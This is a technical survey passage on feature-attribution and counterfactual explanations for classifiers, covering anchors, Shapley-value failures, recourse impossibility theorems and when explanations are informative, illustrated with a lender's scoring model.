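The definitions also apply more naturally to a decision than to a score, because almost any change alters a score a little. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, handle scores by treating two outputs as the same if they differ by at most a chosen amount δ.

### Anchors

A guarantee over all possible inputs usually requires fixing many features. On 21 datasets averaging 27 features, Ignatiev and colleagues found that abductive explanations contained an average of 9 features for sums of trees and almost 20 for small neural networks. Contrastive explanations contained about 2.

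*Anchors*, which LIME's creators proposed in 2018, are shorter because they give up certainty. An anchor is a set of conditions A that the input meets, such that

P( κ(z) = κ(v) | z meets A ) ≥ τ,

where z is a random input and τ is a chosen threshold such as 0.95. With τ = 1 and every possible input having some probability, the conditions must be fully sufficient.

For the example classifier at (1, 0, 0), suppose that all eight inputs are equally likely. The classifier assigns class 0 to three of the four inputs that satisfy the rule "x3 = 0", so the rule's probability is 0.75. The rule "x2 = 0" has a probability of 0.5. Neither is an anchor at τ = 0.95. But if x1 and x2 are both 1 in only 4% of the inputs with x3 = 0, the probability of the first rule rises to 0.96 and it becomes an anchor, although the classifier is the same. The distribution of z therefore matters here as much as the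 neighbourhood does for LIME.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, object that anchors may be logically unsound. A threshold below 1 allows unsound anchors, so the objection applies mainly to readers who take "if x3 = 0, then class 0" as a guarantee. Readers may also learn little about the model even from a sound rule.

### Counterfactuals that hold over a region

A contrastive explanation guarantees that some change to its features works, but it does not guarantee the result if anything else changes too. Ignatiev and colleagues strengthen it into a *conjunctive counterfactual explanation*, which has three parts:

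- the features to change, with their new values;
- the *support*, features that must keep their present values;
- the remaining features, which are free to take any value.

Every input that fits this description must get a different class from v. At (1, 0, 0), one such explanation is to change x2 to 1, keep x1 at 1 and leave x3 free. Another is to change x3 to 1 and leave x1 and x2 free.

Suppose every possible applicant to the lender has an income of at least 1. Raising savings to 2 then guarantees a score of at least 1·2² = 4, so income can be left out of the support. An applicant who reaches that level of savings by taking a lower-paid job in a cheaper city still gets approved, which an ordinary counterfactual at (2, 2) would not show. If an income of 0 is possible, the guarantee fails and income must be added to the support. The support then fixes income at exactly 2, even though any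 higher income would also work, because the definition fixes each feature in the support at a single value rather than a range.

The algorithm has two stages. The first starts with all features allowed to change and fixes them one at a time, as long as changing the remaining ones can still change the class. This gives a contrastive explanation β and an input y in another class that differs from v only on β. The second stage looks for an abductive explanation of y, and the features in it that are not in β form the support.

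This works because every sufficient set for y contains all of β. If one left out part of β, the input with y's values on that set and v's values elsewhere would still get y's class. That input would differ from v on only part of β, which contradicts the minimality of β.

Philosophers usually define counterfactual statements differently. In the tradition of Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true in all the closest possible worlds where A is true. For a classifier, closeness can mean changing as few features as possible. A complete explanation then lists every closest input with a different class. For the input (1, 0, 0), the list reduces to "x2 = 1 or x3 = 1".

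Ignatiev and colleagues compared the two approaches on 3,755 predictions of tree models. Computing conjunctive counterfactuals took a mean of 2.1 seconds and a median of half a second, and every run finished. Listing all the closest inputs hit the five-minute limit in 428 cases. The completed lists had a median of 19 inputs, but the longest had 17,697, too many for an applicant to read.

They also compared their method with three that return a single counterfactual: DiCE, which searches for diverse counterfactuals; Growing Spheres, which samples from ever wider shells around the input; and Wachter and colleagues' penalised search. The last column gives the share of cases in which the conjunctive counterfactual changed no more features than the single one.

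| Model | Method | Valid results (of 3,755) | Mean features changed | Conjunctive changed no more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of trees | DiCE | 3,754 | 2.3 | 87% |
| Sums of trees | Growing Spheres | 3,755 | 3.5 | 95% |
| Sums of trees | Wachter and colleagues | 3,461 | 20.6 | 100% |
| Neural networks | DiCE | 3,755 | 2.1 | 80% |
| Neural networks | Growing Spheres | 3,692 | 9.8 | 97% |
| Neural networks | Wachter and colleagues | 3,357 | 20.1 | 99.7% |

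Conjunctive counterfactuals changed about 2 features on average for both kinds of model. The comparison with Wachter and colleagues' method is less fair than the one with DiCE, because Wachter and colleagues' method minimises the total size of the changes rather than their number. DiCE changed almost as few features as conjunctive counterfactuals and was faster on trees, taking 0.5 seconds on average.

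The size of the guaranteed region varied widely. For trees, 58% of features were free on average, and only 0.2% of the explanations covered a single input. For networks, 17% of features were free on average, and 22% of the explanations covered a single input. Choosing y further from the decision boundary raised the share of free features to 22% and lowered the share of single-input explanations to 12%. The networks were tiny, with at most 1,121 parameters, so the speeds are little evidence of how fast the method would run on large ones.

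One could instead compute an abductive explanation for DiCE's counterfactual. The resulting regions were about as large, but for 23% of DiCE's results on trees, the abductive explanation left out at least one feature that DiCE had changed. The new class did not require that feature to stay at its new value, so advising the applicant to change it may have been unnecessary.

### Axioms for counterfactual explanations

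Shapley's axioms single out one way to divide a payoff. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, apply the axiomatic method to counterfactuals and find that the desirable properties conflict. They treat an explanation E as a set of feature values, such as {x3 = 1}, and state nine axioms:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Success | Every input has at least one explanation |
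| Non-triviality | No explanation is empty |
| Equivalence | Inputs in the same class have the same explanations |
| Feasibility | E contains only values the input already has |
| Coreness | E contains only values shared by every input in the class |
| Sceptical validity | Any input that differs from the original in exactly the features of E is in another class |
| Novelty | E contains no value the input already has |
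| Strong validity | Every input that contains E is in another class |
| Weak validity | Putting E into the original input changes its class |

They prove that seven combinations are impossible. The example classifier is enough to show why some of them clash.

*Success, non-triviality and coreness.* The inputs in class 1 include (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which have no value in common, so an explanation of class 1 that contains only shared values must be empty.

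Success, novelty and strong validity conflict for the input (1, 1, 0), which is in class 1. To guarantee class 0, an explanation must set x1 or x2 to 0 and also specify x3 = 0, because x3 = 1 would restore class 1. But the input already has x3 = 0, so specifying it violates novelty. Conjunctive counterfactuals avoid this conflict by listing the values to keep separately from the values to change.

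*Success, non-triviality, equivalence and novelty.* A different classifier returns 1 when two yes-or-no features agree. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) are both in class 1, so equivalence requires them to have the same explanations. Novelty excludes every 0 because of the first input and every 1 because of the second, so nothing is left to put in an explanation.

The compatible axioms lead to five types of explanation. *Necessary reasons* are present values whose absence would change the class. *Sufficient reasons* are values whose presence would change it. This use of "sufficient" is the reverse of the one in abductive explanations, where sufficient features preserve the class. The table gives the smallest explanations of each type for (1, 0, 0):

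| Type | Defining axioms | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Coreness, non-triviality | {x3 = 0} |
| Sceptical necessary | Feasibility, sceptical validity | {x2 = 0}, {x3 = 0} |
| Global sufficient | Strong validity | {x3 = 1}, {x1 = 1, x2 = 1} |
| Sceptical sufficient | Novelty, strong validity | {x3 = 1} |
| Credulous sufficient | Novelty, weak validity | {x2 = 1}, {x3 = 1} |

The value x2 = 1 is only a credulous reason, because it changes the class of this input but not that of (0, 0, 0). The global types explain a whole class, while the other three explain one input.

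Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing methods return credulous sufficient reasons, including every method that looks for the closest input or the fewest changes. The choice of distance only determines which of these reasons ranks first. This is understandable because credulous reasons are the only local type that always exists. They are also easy to check, with a single evaluation of the model. Checking a sceptical sufficient reason requires ruling out every exception, which is computationally hard in general.

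Amgoud and Cooper conclude that necessary reasons suit people better when they exist, because they are short and cover many possible changes at once. They infer this from earlier research on people's preference for concise explanations and do not test it on users. A loan applicant may well prefer a longer explanation that gives the values to aim for.

### Do Shapley values find the features that matter?

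A feature is *relevant* to a prediction if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation. By duality, it then belongs to at least one contrastive explanation too. An irrelevant feature belongs to neither kind, and it seems natural to expect an attribution method to give it little credit.

Létoffé and colleagues work through a small model that violates this expectation. It has two yes-or-no features, all four inputs are equally likely, and the outputs are:

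| | x2 = 0 | x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| x1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the input (1, 1), the output is 1. Fixing x1 = 1 guarantees that output, and only changing x1 can alter it. So {1} is the only abductive and the only contrastive explanation, and x2 is irrelevant.

The value function is the average output given the known features. It is 0.75 when nothing is known, 1 when x1 is known, 1.25 when x2 is known and 1 when both are. The average rises by 0.25 if x1 becomes known first and falls by 0.25 if it becomes known second. These changes cancel, so x1, the relevant feature, gets an attribution of 0. The irrelevant feature, x2, raises the average by 0.5 if it becomes known first and doesn't change it if it becomes known second, so it gets the mean of the two, 0.25.

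The features are independent, so the conditional and interventional versions agree, and the choice between them does not cause this result. Part of the cause is averaging over baselines, which can cancel real effects, as it can with Integrated Gradients. Here, x1 gets +0.5 with the baseline (0, 0) and −0.5 with (0, 1). x2 gets all its credit from comparisons with inputs where x1 = 0, which is where it affects the output.

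Other models have the same problem. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) demonstrates it with exact Shapley values, so poor estimates cannot be the cause. Marques-Silva and Huang give a decision tree with four yes-or-no features in which {2, 3, 4} is the only abductive explanation, yet feature 1 has the largest absolute Shapley value. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the result to models whose output changes at a bounded rate, so abrupt jumps in output are not the cause either.

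Some of the examples are less convincing. In one that Létoffé and colleagues repeat, a classifier has the classes 0, 1, 4 and 7, and the value function averages these labels as if they were quantities. Renumbering the classes would change the Shapley values without changing which features are relevant. Analysts normally explain the probability of a class, which avoids this. The proofs also show only that bad cases exist. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves the question of which functions have the problem, and so how common it is, to future research.

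One possible defence is that Shapley values measure something else. They divide the difference between the output and its average, which is 0.25 in the two-feature model, among the features. Someone who learns only that x2 = 1 would expect a higher output, and the attribution correctly reflects this. The defence is sound, but it means that a Shapley value does not measure how much the prediction depends on a feature, as is commonly assumed. In this model, changing x2 because of its higher score would not change the prediction.

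The critics' own remedy is to keep Shapley's formula and change the value function. *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the flaws entirely to the usual value function, and the replacement asks only whether the known features are sufficient for the prediction:

v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient, and 0 otherwise.

In the two-feature model, this gives 1 to x1 and 0 to x2. For κ at (1, 0, 0), it gives (0, ½, ½). Adding a feature can make an insufficient set sufficient only if that feature belongs to an abductive explanation, so irrelevant features always get 0 and relevant ones always get a positive share. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) outlines a simple change to the SHAP software that corrects some of the faults.

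The new scores lose information that the old ones had, because they have no sign and add up to 1 instead of to a difference in the model's output. If income and savings can take any non-negative value, every declined applicant with some income and some savings gets (½, ½) from the lender's model, whether their score is 0.1 or 3.9. The new value function is therefore good for ranking features by their role in keeping a decision in place, but poor for describing how the applicant's score arose.

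### Measuring necessity and sufficiency by degrees

Strict sufficiency is rare for single features, so Mothilal and colleagues measure it by degree, using Joseph Halpern's theory of causes. The *necessity* of a feature is how often changing it alone changes the class. Its *sufficiency* is how often the class stays the same when the feature keeps its value and the others vary. Anchors use a similar idea of partial sufficiency.

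Even in a simple model, a feature can be necessary for a prediction when its attribution score is much lower than another feature's. Let the class be 1 if 0.45x1 + 0.1x2 is at least 0.5, with both features between 0 and 1, and consider the input (1, 1). LIME and SHAP give x1 much more weight because its coefficient is larger. But lowering x1 to 0.88 changes the class, and so does lowering x2 to 0.49.

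One study tested attributions on real data by taking the three features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest for each of 200 people in each of three datasets on income and credit. It then searched for counterfactuals while allowing only one of these features to change, to measure necessity, or every feature except that one, to measure sufficiency.

On German credit data with 20 features, the necessity of each of the top three features was at most 50%, and often below 30%. Searches that could change all the features outside the top three succeeded almost every time. Sufficiency was close to 0 on the German and census data. On LendingClub data, the dominant feature was a loan grade that the company assigns. LIME ranked it first for 98% of people and SHAP for 73%, but even its sufficiency stayed below 20%.

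These low figures are partly a result of the test. A search that can change seventeen features has far more options than one that can change only one. The researchers also requested up to eight different counterfactuals per person and measured the share found. A yes-or-no feature has only one other value, so it cannot score above one in eight when eight are requested. Low sufficiency is to be expected given the length of abductive explanations, since a single feature seldom fixes a prediction.

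The order of the features is better evidence because it compares single features with each other. Higher-ranked features were generally more necessary, which supports using LIME and SHAP as rough guides. One exception was in a model with 222 features that predicts hospital admission from emergency-room data, where changing LIME's third-ranked feature gave almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first. For about a quarter of the patients, that third feature was the severity level assigned by the triage nurse.

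Mothilal and colleagues also turned counterfactuals into importance scores by counting how often each feature changes across a set of counterfactuals. On the German data, the two features that DiCE changed most often ranked 13th and 18th on average under LIME. They present such differences as a reason to use several methods together, not as a fault in either method.

### When counting changes gives Shapley values

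*On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that this kind of counting agrees exactly with Shapley values under certain conditions. The Shapley values must use the counterfactuals as baselines and explain the decision (0 or 1) instead of the score. If a counterfactual changes c features, the count must give each one a share of 1/c. Each counterfactual must also be *maximally sparse*, which means that undoing any of its changes restores the original decision.

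The proof starts from the counterfactual and switches the features back to their original values in random order. By sparsity, the first changed feature to switch back restores the decision, so it gets the full credit of 1 and the later ones add nothing. Each of the c changed features is equally likely to come first, so each has a Shapley value of 1/c. With several counterfactuals, both methods average the results.

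Without sparsity, they can differ widely. Take six yes-or-no features, all equal to 1, and a decision that is positive if x1 and (x2 or (x3 and x4)). Suppose that the counterfactual sets the first five features to 0:

| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | x5 | x6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values of the decision | 7/12 | 3/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of changes | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 0 |

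Counting gives x5 as much credit as x1, although the model ignores x5. The Shapley values distinguish x1, which every positive decision requires, from features that matter only in combination. The sufficiency-based value function gives the same values here, because raising a feature from 0 to 1 never turns a positive decision negative.

For yes-or-no features, a maximally sparse counterfactual changes exactly the features in a contrastive explanation. The contrastive explanations in this example are {1}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}. (The paper lists {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}, which are the abductive explanations.) Averaging over the three contrastive explanations gives (1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6, 0, 0) by either method. The methods now agree, but both give x1 and x2 the same score, which the earlier Shapley values did not.

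Albini and colleagues measured how much each condition changes the ranking of features in tree models trained on three credit and income datasets. Normalising the counts hardly mattered, as the rankings before and after had a correlation of at least 0.97. Requiring sparse counterfactuals mattered much more. The correlation between the rankings from ordinary and sparse counterfactuals was between 0.43 and 0.84 for methods based on Shapley values, and between 0.03 and 0.77 for those based on counting, so in at least one case the two rankings were almost unrelated.

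They therefore warn against using change counts to measure importance unless the counterfactuals are sparse. Many search methods also change features to make a counterfactual more plausible, and a count includes those changes along with the ones that altered the decision.

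## What an explanation allows its reader to infer

People use explanations of one prediction to draw conclusions about others. Günther and colleagues describe a doctor who infers from a patient's SHAP values what would happen if treatment changed the highlighted feature. This inference concerns the model's output at inputs other than the patient's. Three theorems show when such claims do not follow from the explanation.

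### Attributions and local behaviour

Take a model with one feature, an input at x = 0 and a baseline of 1. The model could be either of these:

f(x) = x or g(x) = 2x² − x.

Both models return 0 at the input and 1 at the baseline. With a single feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference between these outputs, so every complete method gives 0 − 1 = −1 for both. Yet the slope at 0 is 1 for f and −1 for g. A small increase in x therefore raises the score under f and lowers it under g, and a reader cannot tell from the attribution which model it came from.

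Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any method that is complete and *linear*, the same thing can happen with any local behaviour and any attribution. A method is linear here if, whenever a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. In 3x1 + x2², for example, x1 must get the same attribution as in the model 3x1. Integrated Gradients and interventional SHAP are both complete and linear. Conditional SHAP can fail to be linear when features are correlated, so the theorem does not cover it, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect that a different proof would give a similar result.

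The theorem assumes that the baseline distribution has some probability outside the neighbourhood the reader is asking about. It also assumes that, for any local behaviour in question, the class of possible models contains functions that behave that way near x and consist of a few linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this second assumption.

Suppose the reader wants to know whether the score rises or falls with a feature near x. A *test* is any rule that turns the attribution into a probability of answering "falls". Its *specificity* is the lowest probability of a correct answer among all models whose score rises, and its *sensitivity* is the lowest among all models whose score falls. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each, and always answering "falls" gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. The two add up to 1 for any test that ignores the attribution, and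 the theorem states that no test based on a complete and linear attribution can achieve a higher sum.

The proof constructs a model with any desired behaviour near x and any desired attribution. The model depends on only one feature, so that feature's attribution is the output at x minus the average output at the baseline. A linear piece outside the neighbourhood can set that average to any value. In the example, the model equals −x up to x = 0.25, where its output is −0.25. If it then continues with a slope of 5/3, it reaches 1 at the baseline and the attribution is −1. With a slope of −13, it reaches −10 and the attribution is 10.

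A rising model and a falling model can therefore have the same attribution. If the test returns "falls" with probability p for that attribution, its specificity is at most 1 − p and its sensitivity at most p, so their sum is at most 1.

Completeness and linearity are compatible, since SHAP satisfies both. The attribution of −1 is also correct, because it equals the difference between the input's score and the baseline's. The theorem limits what a reader can infer from that number without knowing more about the model. A reader who knows that the model is a straight line can divide −1 by the input's difference from the baseline, also −1, to get the slope, 1.

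Bilodeau and colleagues cite a cancer-trial study that concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near 0 had no effect on survival. The theorem does not apply directly, because it needs features with more than a few possible values, and a criterion has only two (used or not used). The conclusion is still unsafe, because effects of opposite sign can cancel to give a Shapley value near 0.

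Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient, unlike SHAP, reliably shows whether a model responds to sufficiently small changes. But how small the changes must be depends on the model. The function K·x² has a slope of 0 at x = 0 for every K, but with a large enough K it changes substantially within any given distance of 0. A reader can therefore rely on the gradient over a given distance only if they know how fast the slope can change.

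The theorem concerns the worst case, but errors can also be common on average. Consider models of the form a·x² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. Let the input be 1 and the baseline −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability. The attribution is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1, so their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.78, as it is for about 31% of these models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the rate is between 25% and 50% for a family of such examples.

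### Experiments with trained networks

Attributions might be more reliable for trained models than the theorem suggests. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and explained 20 test inputs for each network. Five of the datasets were tabular, covering wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and the age of abalone, and three consisted of images.

They then moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range. This showed whether the output was higher on average with the feature above or below its current value, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They tried to predict the direction from whether the attribution exceeded a threshold, and the sensitivity from whether the attribution's absolute value exceeded it. They repeated this for 40 thresholds.

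SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, all the methods did about as well as guessing.

The comparison favours gradients and similar methods because both questions are about small changes. The experiment's version of LIME also used narrow Gaussian noise, so it estimates nearly the same slopes as SmoothGrad.

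The test probably explains part of the poor result for Integrated Gradients. For a linear score with slope 3 and the mean as baseline, the attribution is 3·(x − mean). It is negative for everyone below the mean, even though increasing x would raise everyone's score. With the feature's minimum as baseline, nobody is below the baseline and the sign is always right. Bilodeau and colleagues did find that the mean was generally the worse baseline. A reader who allowed for each input's distance from the baseline might have done better than their test. The theorem would still limit such a reader, because it covers any use of the attribution at a known input and baseline.

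### Asking the model directly

Someone who can run the model can avoid the problem by evaluating the model at the inputs in question. Bilodeau and colleagues show how many evaluations this takes if the model is *L-Lipschitz*, meaning that its outputs at any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs.

Let L be 1, and suppose an auditor wants to know whether increasing a feature by up to 0.05 can raise the output by 0.01 or more. If some increase does so, the output is also above its original value for every increase within 0.01 of that one. Three evenly spaced evaluations are therefore enough to detect the change.

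If ten features can change together, the same grid needs 3¹⁰ = 59,049 evaluations. Bilodeau and colleagues instead choose inputs at random, and calculate that about 20,000 evaluations detect such a change with over 90% probability and never raise a false alarm. Their figure assumes that the change is not concentrated at the edge of the range, where random inputs are less likely to find it. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of features, and they prove that no strategy can avoid this in the worst case.

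Many practical questions are much narrower. For example, the applicant at (2, 1) may want to know whether savings of 1.5 would bring approval. One evaluation of the lender's model, f(x1, x2) = x1·x2², is enough to answer this. The score at (2, 1.5) is 4.5, which is high enough for approval.

### Advice that changes smoothly

Suppose a lender approves small unsecured loans and large loans secured on property, but declines amounts in between. Let x be the requested amount, measured from the middle of this gap and scaled so that the lender approves when x ≤ −1 or x ≥ 1. Each applicant can change x by at most 1.5.

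Applicants below −0.5 can get approval only by asking for less, and applicants above 0.5 only by asking for more. Those in between can do either. An attribution that always points towards available recourse must therefore be negative below −0.5 and positive above 0.5. If it also changes continuously with x, it must be 0 somewhere in between. An attribution of 0 gives no direction, even though an applicant there has recourse available.

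Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, turn this argument into a general theorem. They call an attribution *recourse sensitive* if it points from x towards an input that the person can reach and that gives a good enough result. The attribution can have any length, point towards any of several suitable inputs, and take any value for people who have no recourse. The theorem covers goals that depend only on the model's outputs before and after the change, such as getting approved or raising a score by a fixed amount. For every such goal that some change in output can achieve, there is a continuous model for which no attribution is both recourse sensitive and continuous. With several features, the proof places the one-dimensional conflict along a line through the input space.

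The theorem still allows both properties for some models. In the loan example, the conflict disappears if applicants can change their requests only by less than 1. Nobody can then reach both kinds of approval, applicants near the middle can reach neither, and the attribution can pass through 0 there. Fokkema and colleagues determine exactly which models have the conflict when a person can change only one feature.

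On such a model, each method must either be discontinuous or sometimes fail to point to recourse. SmoothGrad is always continuous, so it sometimes fails to point to recourse. For f(x) = x² and a person who wants a higher score, it returns 2x, which is 0 at x = 0 even though moving either way would raise the score. A nearest counterfactual always points to recourse when there is any, so it must be discontinuous. In the loan example, the nearest counterfactual for an applicant at −0.01 is to ask for 0.99 less, while for an applicant at 0.01 it is to ask for 0.99 more.

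Fokkema and colleagues also tested the methods on a simple photo checker that accepts a picture if the brightness of the person differs enough from that of the background. For a picture with almost no contrast, the gradient methods gave every pixel 0, SHAP gave every pixel a barely visible negative value, and LIME gave every pixel a large positive value when the person and the background were its two parts. Making all the pixels brighter or darker together would not change the contrast, so none of these attributions would have helped someone get the photo accepted. This is less of a problem for SHAP and Integrated Gradients, because their attributions are not meant to show how to change the input.

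There are several ways to avoid the conflict:

- *Restrict the model.* If the approved region is convex, the nearest counterfactual in ordinary (Euclidean) distance is unique and changes continuously. This covers the lender's model but few neural networks.
- *Return a set of explanations.* Applicants near the middle of the loan example would all learn that they can ask for less or more. The set changes only where an option goes out of reach.
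- *Use more abstract features.* "Increase the contrast" is the right advice for every rejected picture, whereas the right change to a particular pixel varies.

Fokkema and colleagues consider accepting jumps at rare points but find this unsatisfactory, because even if the points with two equally near counterfactuals have probability 0, everyone close to such a point has near neighbours who get very different advice. They still conclude that recourse should take priority over continuity. This seems right, because both applicants near the middle of the loan example get advice that works. Returning both options is better still, since one may be much easier for a particular person.

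The theorem is about small changes in the input. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) separately proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete.

### Informative explanations

Günther and colleagues let F be the class of models that the reader considers possible based on prior knowledge. The prediction f(x) rules out some of them, leaving the class F_predict of models that make the same prediction for x. The explanation may rule out more, leaving the class F_explain of models for which the explanation is also valid.

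An explanation is *informative* if this second step restricts the model's possible behaviour elsewhere. More precisely, for a random sample of n inputs, there must be a positive probability that some model in F_predict produces a list of outputs that no model in F_explain produces. If an explanation is uninformative for every n, then for practically any finite dataset, it rules out no list of outputs that was possible before.

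Ruling out some models is not enough to make an explanation informative. A decision tree's output is constant between splits, so a gradient of 0 at x shows only that no split passes through x. Any such split can be moved slightly without changing the tree's outputs on the sample.

The lender's model shows how much depends on prior knowledge. Suppose the applicant at (2, 1) knows that the score has the form c·x1^a·x2^b, with positive a, b and c, and that approval requires a score of 4. The methods then narrow down the formula by very different amounts:

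| Information | Value | Formulas still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | Any a and b, with c = 2^(1−a) |
| Score and Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | (1, 1) | The same as with the score alone |
| Score and Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (2/3, 4/3) | Only those with b = 2a |
| Score and weak counterfactual | (2, 1.5) | Only those with b of at least 1.71 |
| Score and gradient | (1, 4) | Only x1·x2² |
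| Score and strong counterfactual, Euclidean distance | About (2.12, 1.37) | Only x1·x2² |

The Shapley values add no information here because they split every such product equally, but the applicant can work out the whole formula from the gradient. If the applicant knows only that the score is a differentiable function, however, the same gradient is uninformative.

Günther and colleagues prove results of this kind for much broader classes:

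| Explanation | Uninformative on | Informative on |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with bounded slopes; polynomials of any degree | Functions whose slopes are bounded and change at a bounded rate; polynomials with bounded degree and coefficients |
| Interventional SHAP | Trees of any depth; additive models built from such trees | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
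| Anchor with precision 1 | | Trees of any depth |
| Weak counterfactual | Trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions | Trees of limited depth; Lipschitz functions, if the counterfactual's score is also known |
| Strong counterfactual | | Trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions |

(An anchor's *precision* is the share of inputs satisfying its rule that get the same decision as x.)

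The negative results all use the fact that a rich class contains models that agree with the explanation but behave in any desired way at the sampled inputs. For gradients, we can take any model with the right score at x, replace it with the explained model in a tiny ball around x, and join the two smoothly. The new model has the required gradient, and its outputs outside the ball are unchanged.

SHAP uses outputs far from x, but the SHAP values at x depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with x. If features vary continuously, a randomly chosen person almost never has exactly the applicant's income or savings. A deep enough tree can therefore put each sampled person in a tiny leaf with any output, then adjust its outputs in another region to restore the average, without changing the SHAP values at x. This argument does not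 work for features such as number of children, where many people share a value.

SHAP is uninformative even for additive models. It recovers their components exactly, but at one input it gives only each component's value relative to that component's average. If the component is a tree of unlimited depth, the reader can't infer anything from that value about the component's values at nearby inputs. A reader who sees a curve in SHAP values from many inputs is assuming that the model does nothing unexpected between those inputs.

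An anchor with a precision of 95% allows exceptions in 5% of its region, and those exceptions could be exactly where the sampled inputs are. A precision of 100% allows no exceptions.

### Why strong counterfactuals are different

A strong counterfactual guarantees that the decision stays the same throughout a region around x, whereas a weak one does not constrain how a rich model behaves nearby. For the applicant at (2, 1), the region extends to a Euclidean distance of about 0.39. If customers' data vary continuously, a customer has a positive probability of falling in this region, so the explanation rules out real possibilities even when the model can be arbitrarily complex.

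The guarantee covers only refusals, though, so the applicant cannot infer that inputs slightly beyond the counterfactual would be approved. It also depends on the search having found the nearest input, which most software cannot ensure.

Restricting the search can also weaken the guarantee. If a program looks only for the smallest change to a single feature, its result rules out a different decision only on the lines along which one feature varies, and with continuous features these lines have probability 0. Günther and colleagues show that such counterfactuals are again uninformative for complex models, though an applicant may find them easier to follow.

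Collecting more explanations does not help the other methods. The negative results hold for any finite number, because a rich model can satisfy each explanation by changing its behaviour on a tiny part of the input space. Anchors with overlapping regions are an exception. Suppose a rule covers 10% of customers with a precision of 95%, and a narrower rule inside it covers 5% with a precision of 90%. Each rule fails for 0.5% of all customers, so all the failures lie within the narrower rule and the rest of the wider region has none.

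### Are the worst cases realistic?

One objection is that trained models are not arbitrary members of these classes, because training fits them to data and may favour simple functions. A model could change its behaviour in a tiny ball around one applicant, but nobody expects training to produce such a model by accident.

Some of the evidence supports this objection. Gradients and LIME sometimes worked well on Bilodeau and colleagues' tabular networks. Enouen and Liu found that additive models match complex ones on many tabular datasets, which suggests that the complex models often gain little from elaborate interactions between features. Günther and colleagues also cite studies finding that people can often interpret the gradients of image classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples.

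Other evidence suggests that these problems occur in practice. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing on ordinary trained networks. Smilkov and colleagues found slopes that fluctuated sharply between images that look identical. Günther and colleagues showed a random forest whose decision changes as soon as one moves slightly away from the counterfactual.

The objection is weakest against Fokkema and colleagues' theorem, because a quadratic function is enough to create the conflict. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem needs only a function made of a few straight pieces, which any moderately sized network can produce. Günther and colleagues' constructions are the least realistic, since they can require extremely abrupt changes.

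Their definition also counts only what the reader can rule out with certainty. An analyst who sees similar gradients at a thousand nearby inputs has good reason to think the model is smooth there, even though it might not be. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic reasoning to future work and accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data or finding bugs.

The theorems are poor predictors of how often an explanation will mislead an engineer, who can check a guess by running the model again. They matter more for an applicant who cannot run the model and has no reason to trust the company that built it. That applicant needs to know which properties of the model justify a conclusion drawn from the explanation.

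### What added knowledge restores

If income is at most 3 and savings are at most 2, the gradient of the lender's score changes by at most β = 8 times the distance moved. The error of the straight-line prediction from the gradient is then at most β/2 = 4 times the squared distance, and the same β/2 formula holds for any such bound β.

If the applicant saves 0.1 more, the gradient predicts a score of 2.4 with an error of at most 0.04. The true score is 2.42. For the 0.41 more that the applicant needs, the predicted score is 3.66 with an error of up to 0.69, which is too large to tell whether the lender would approve. With the gradient and the bound, a reader can reliably predict the effect of small changes and see when a change is too large for the prediction to be useful.

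Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient becomes informative if the explanation also includes a bound on how fast the gradient can change, and this bound only has to hold within some radius of x.

A Lipschitz bound similarly lets the reader of a counterfactual infer the decision at nearby points. Within the same limits on income and savings, the lender's score changes by at most 12.7 times the distance between two applicants. The counterfactual (2, 1.5) scores 4.5, which is 0.5 above the threshold, so the lender approves everyone within 0.5/12.7 ≈ 0.04 of it. An applicant who reaches savings of 1.47 instead of 1.5 is still approved. The nearest counterfactual has no such margin because it lies on the threshold.

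Limiting the slope helps less consistently with attributions. In the one-feature example, if the slope cannot exceed 1 in either direction, an attribution of −1 means the score must rise steadily all the way from 0 to 1. An attribution of 0 is still compatible with a score that first rises and one that first falls. This is why Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which requires a test to work for every model, still holds for suitable classes of Lipschitz models.

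For trees, the useful fact is the depth. If the applicant knows that the lender uses a tree with a single split, they can infer from a refusal at (2, 1) and an approval at (2, 1.5) that the split is on savings, between 1 and 1.5. The lender must then approve everyone with savings above 1.5. If the tree has depth 10, the same counterfactual is still informative by the definition, but the applicant can infer very little from it. The proof uses only the fact that the counterfactual occupies one of at most 1,024 leaves, so fewer remain for other inputs.

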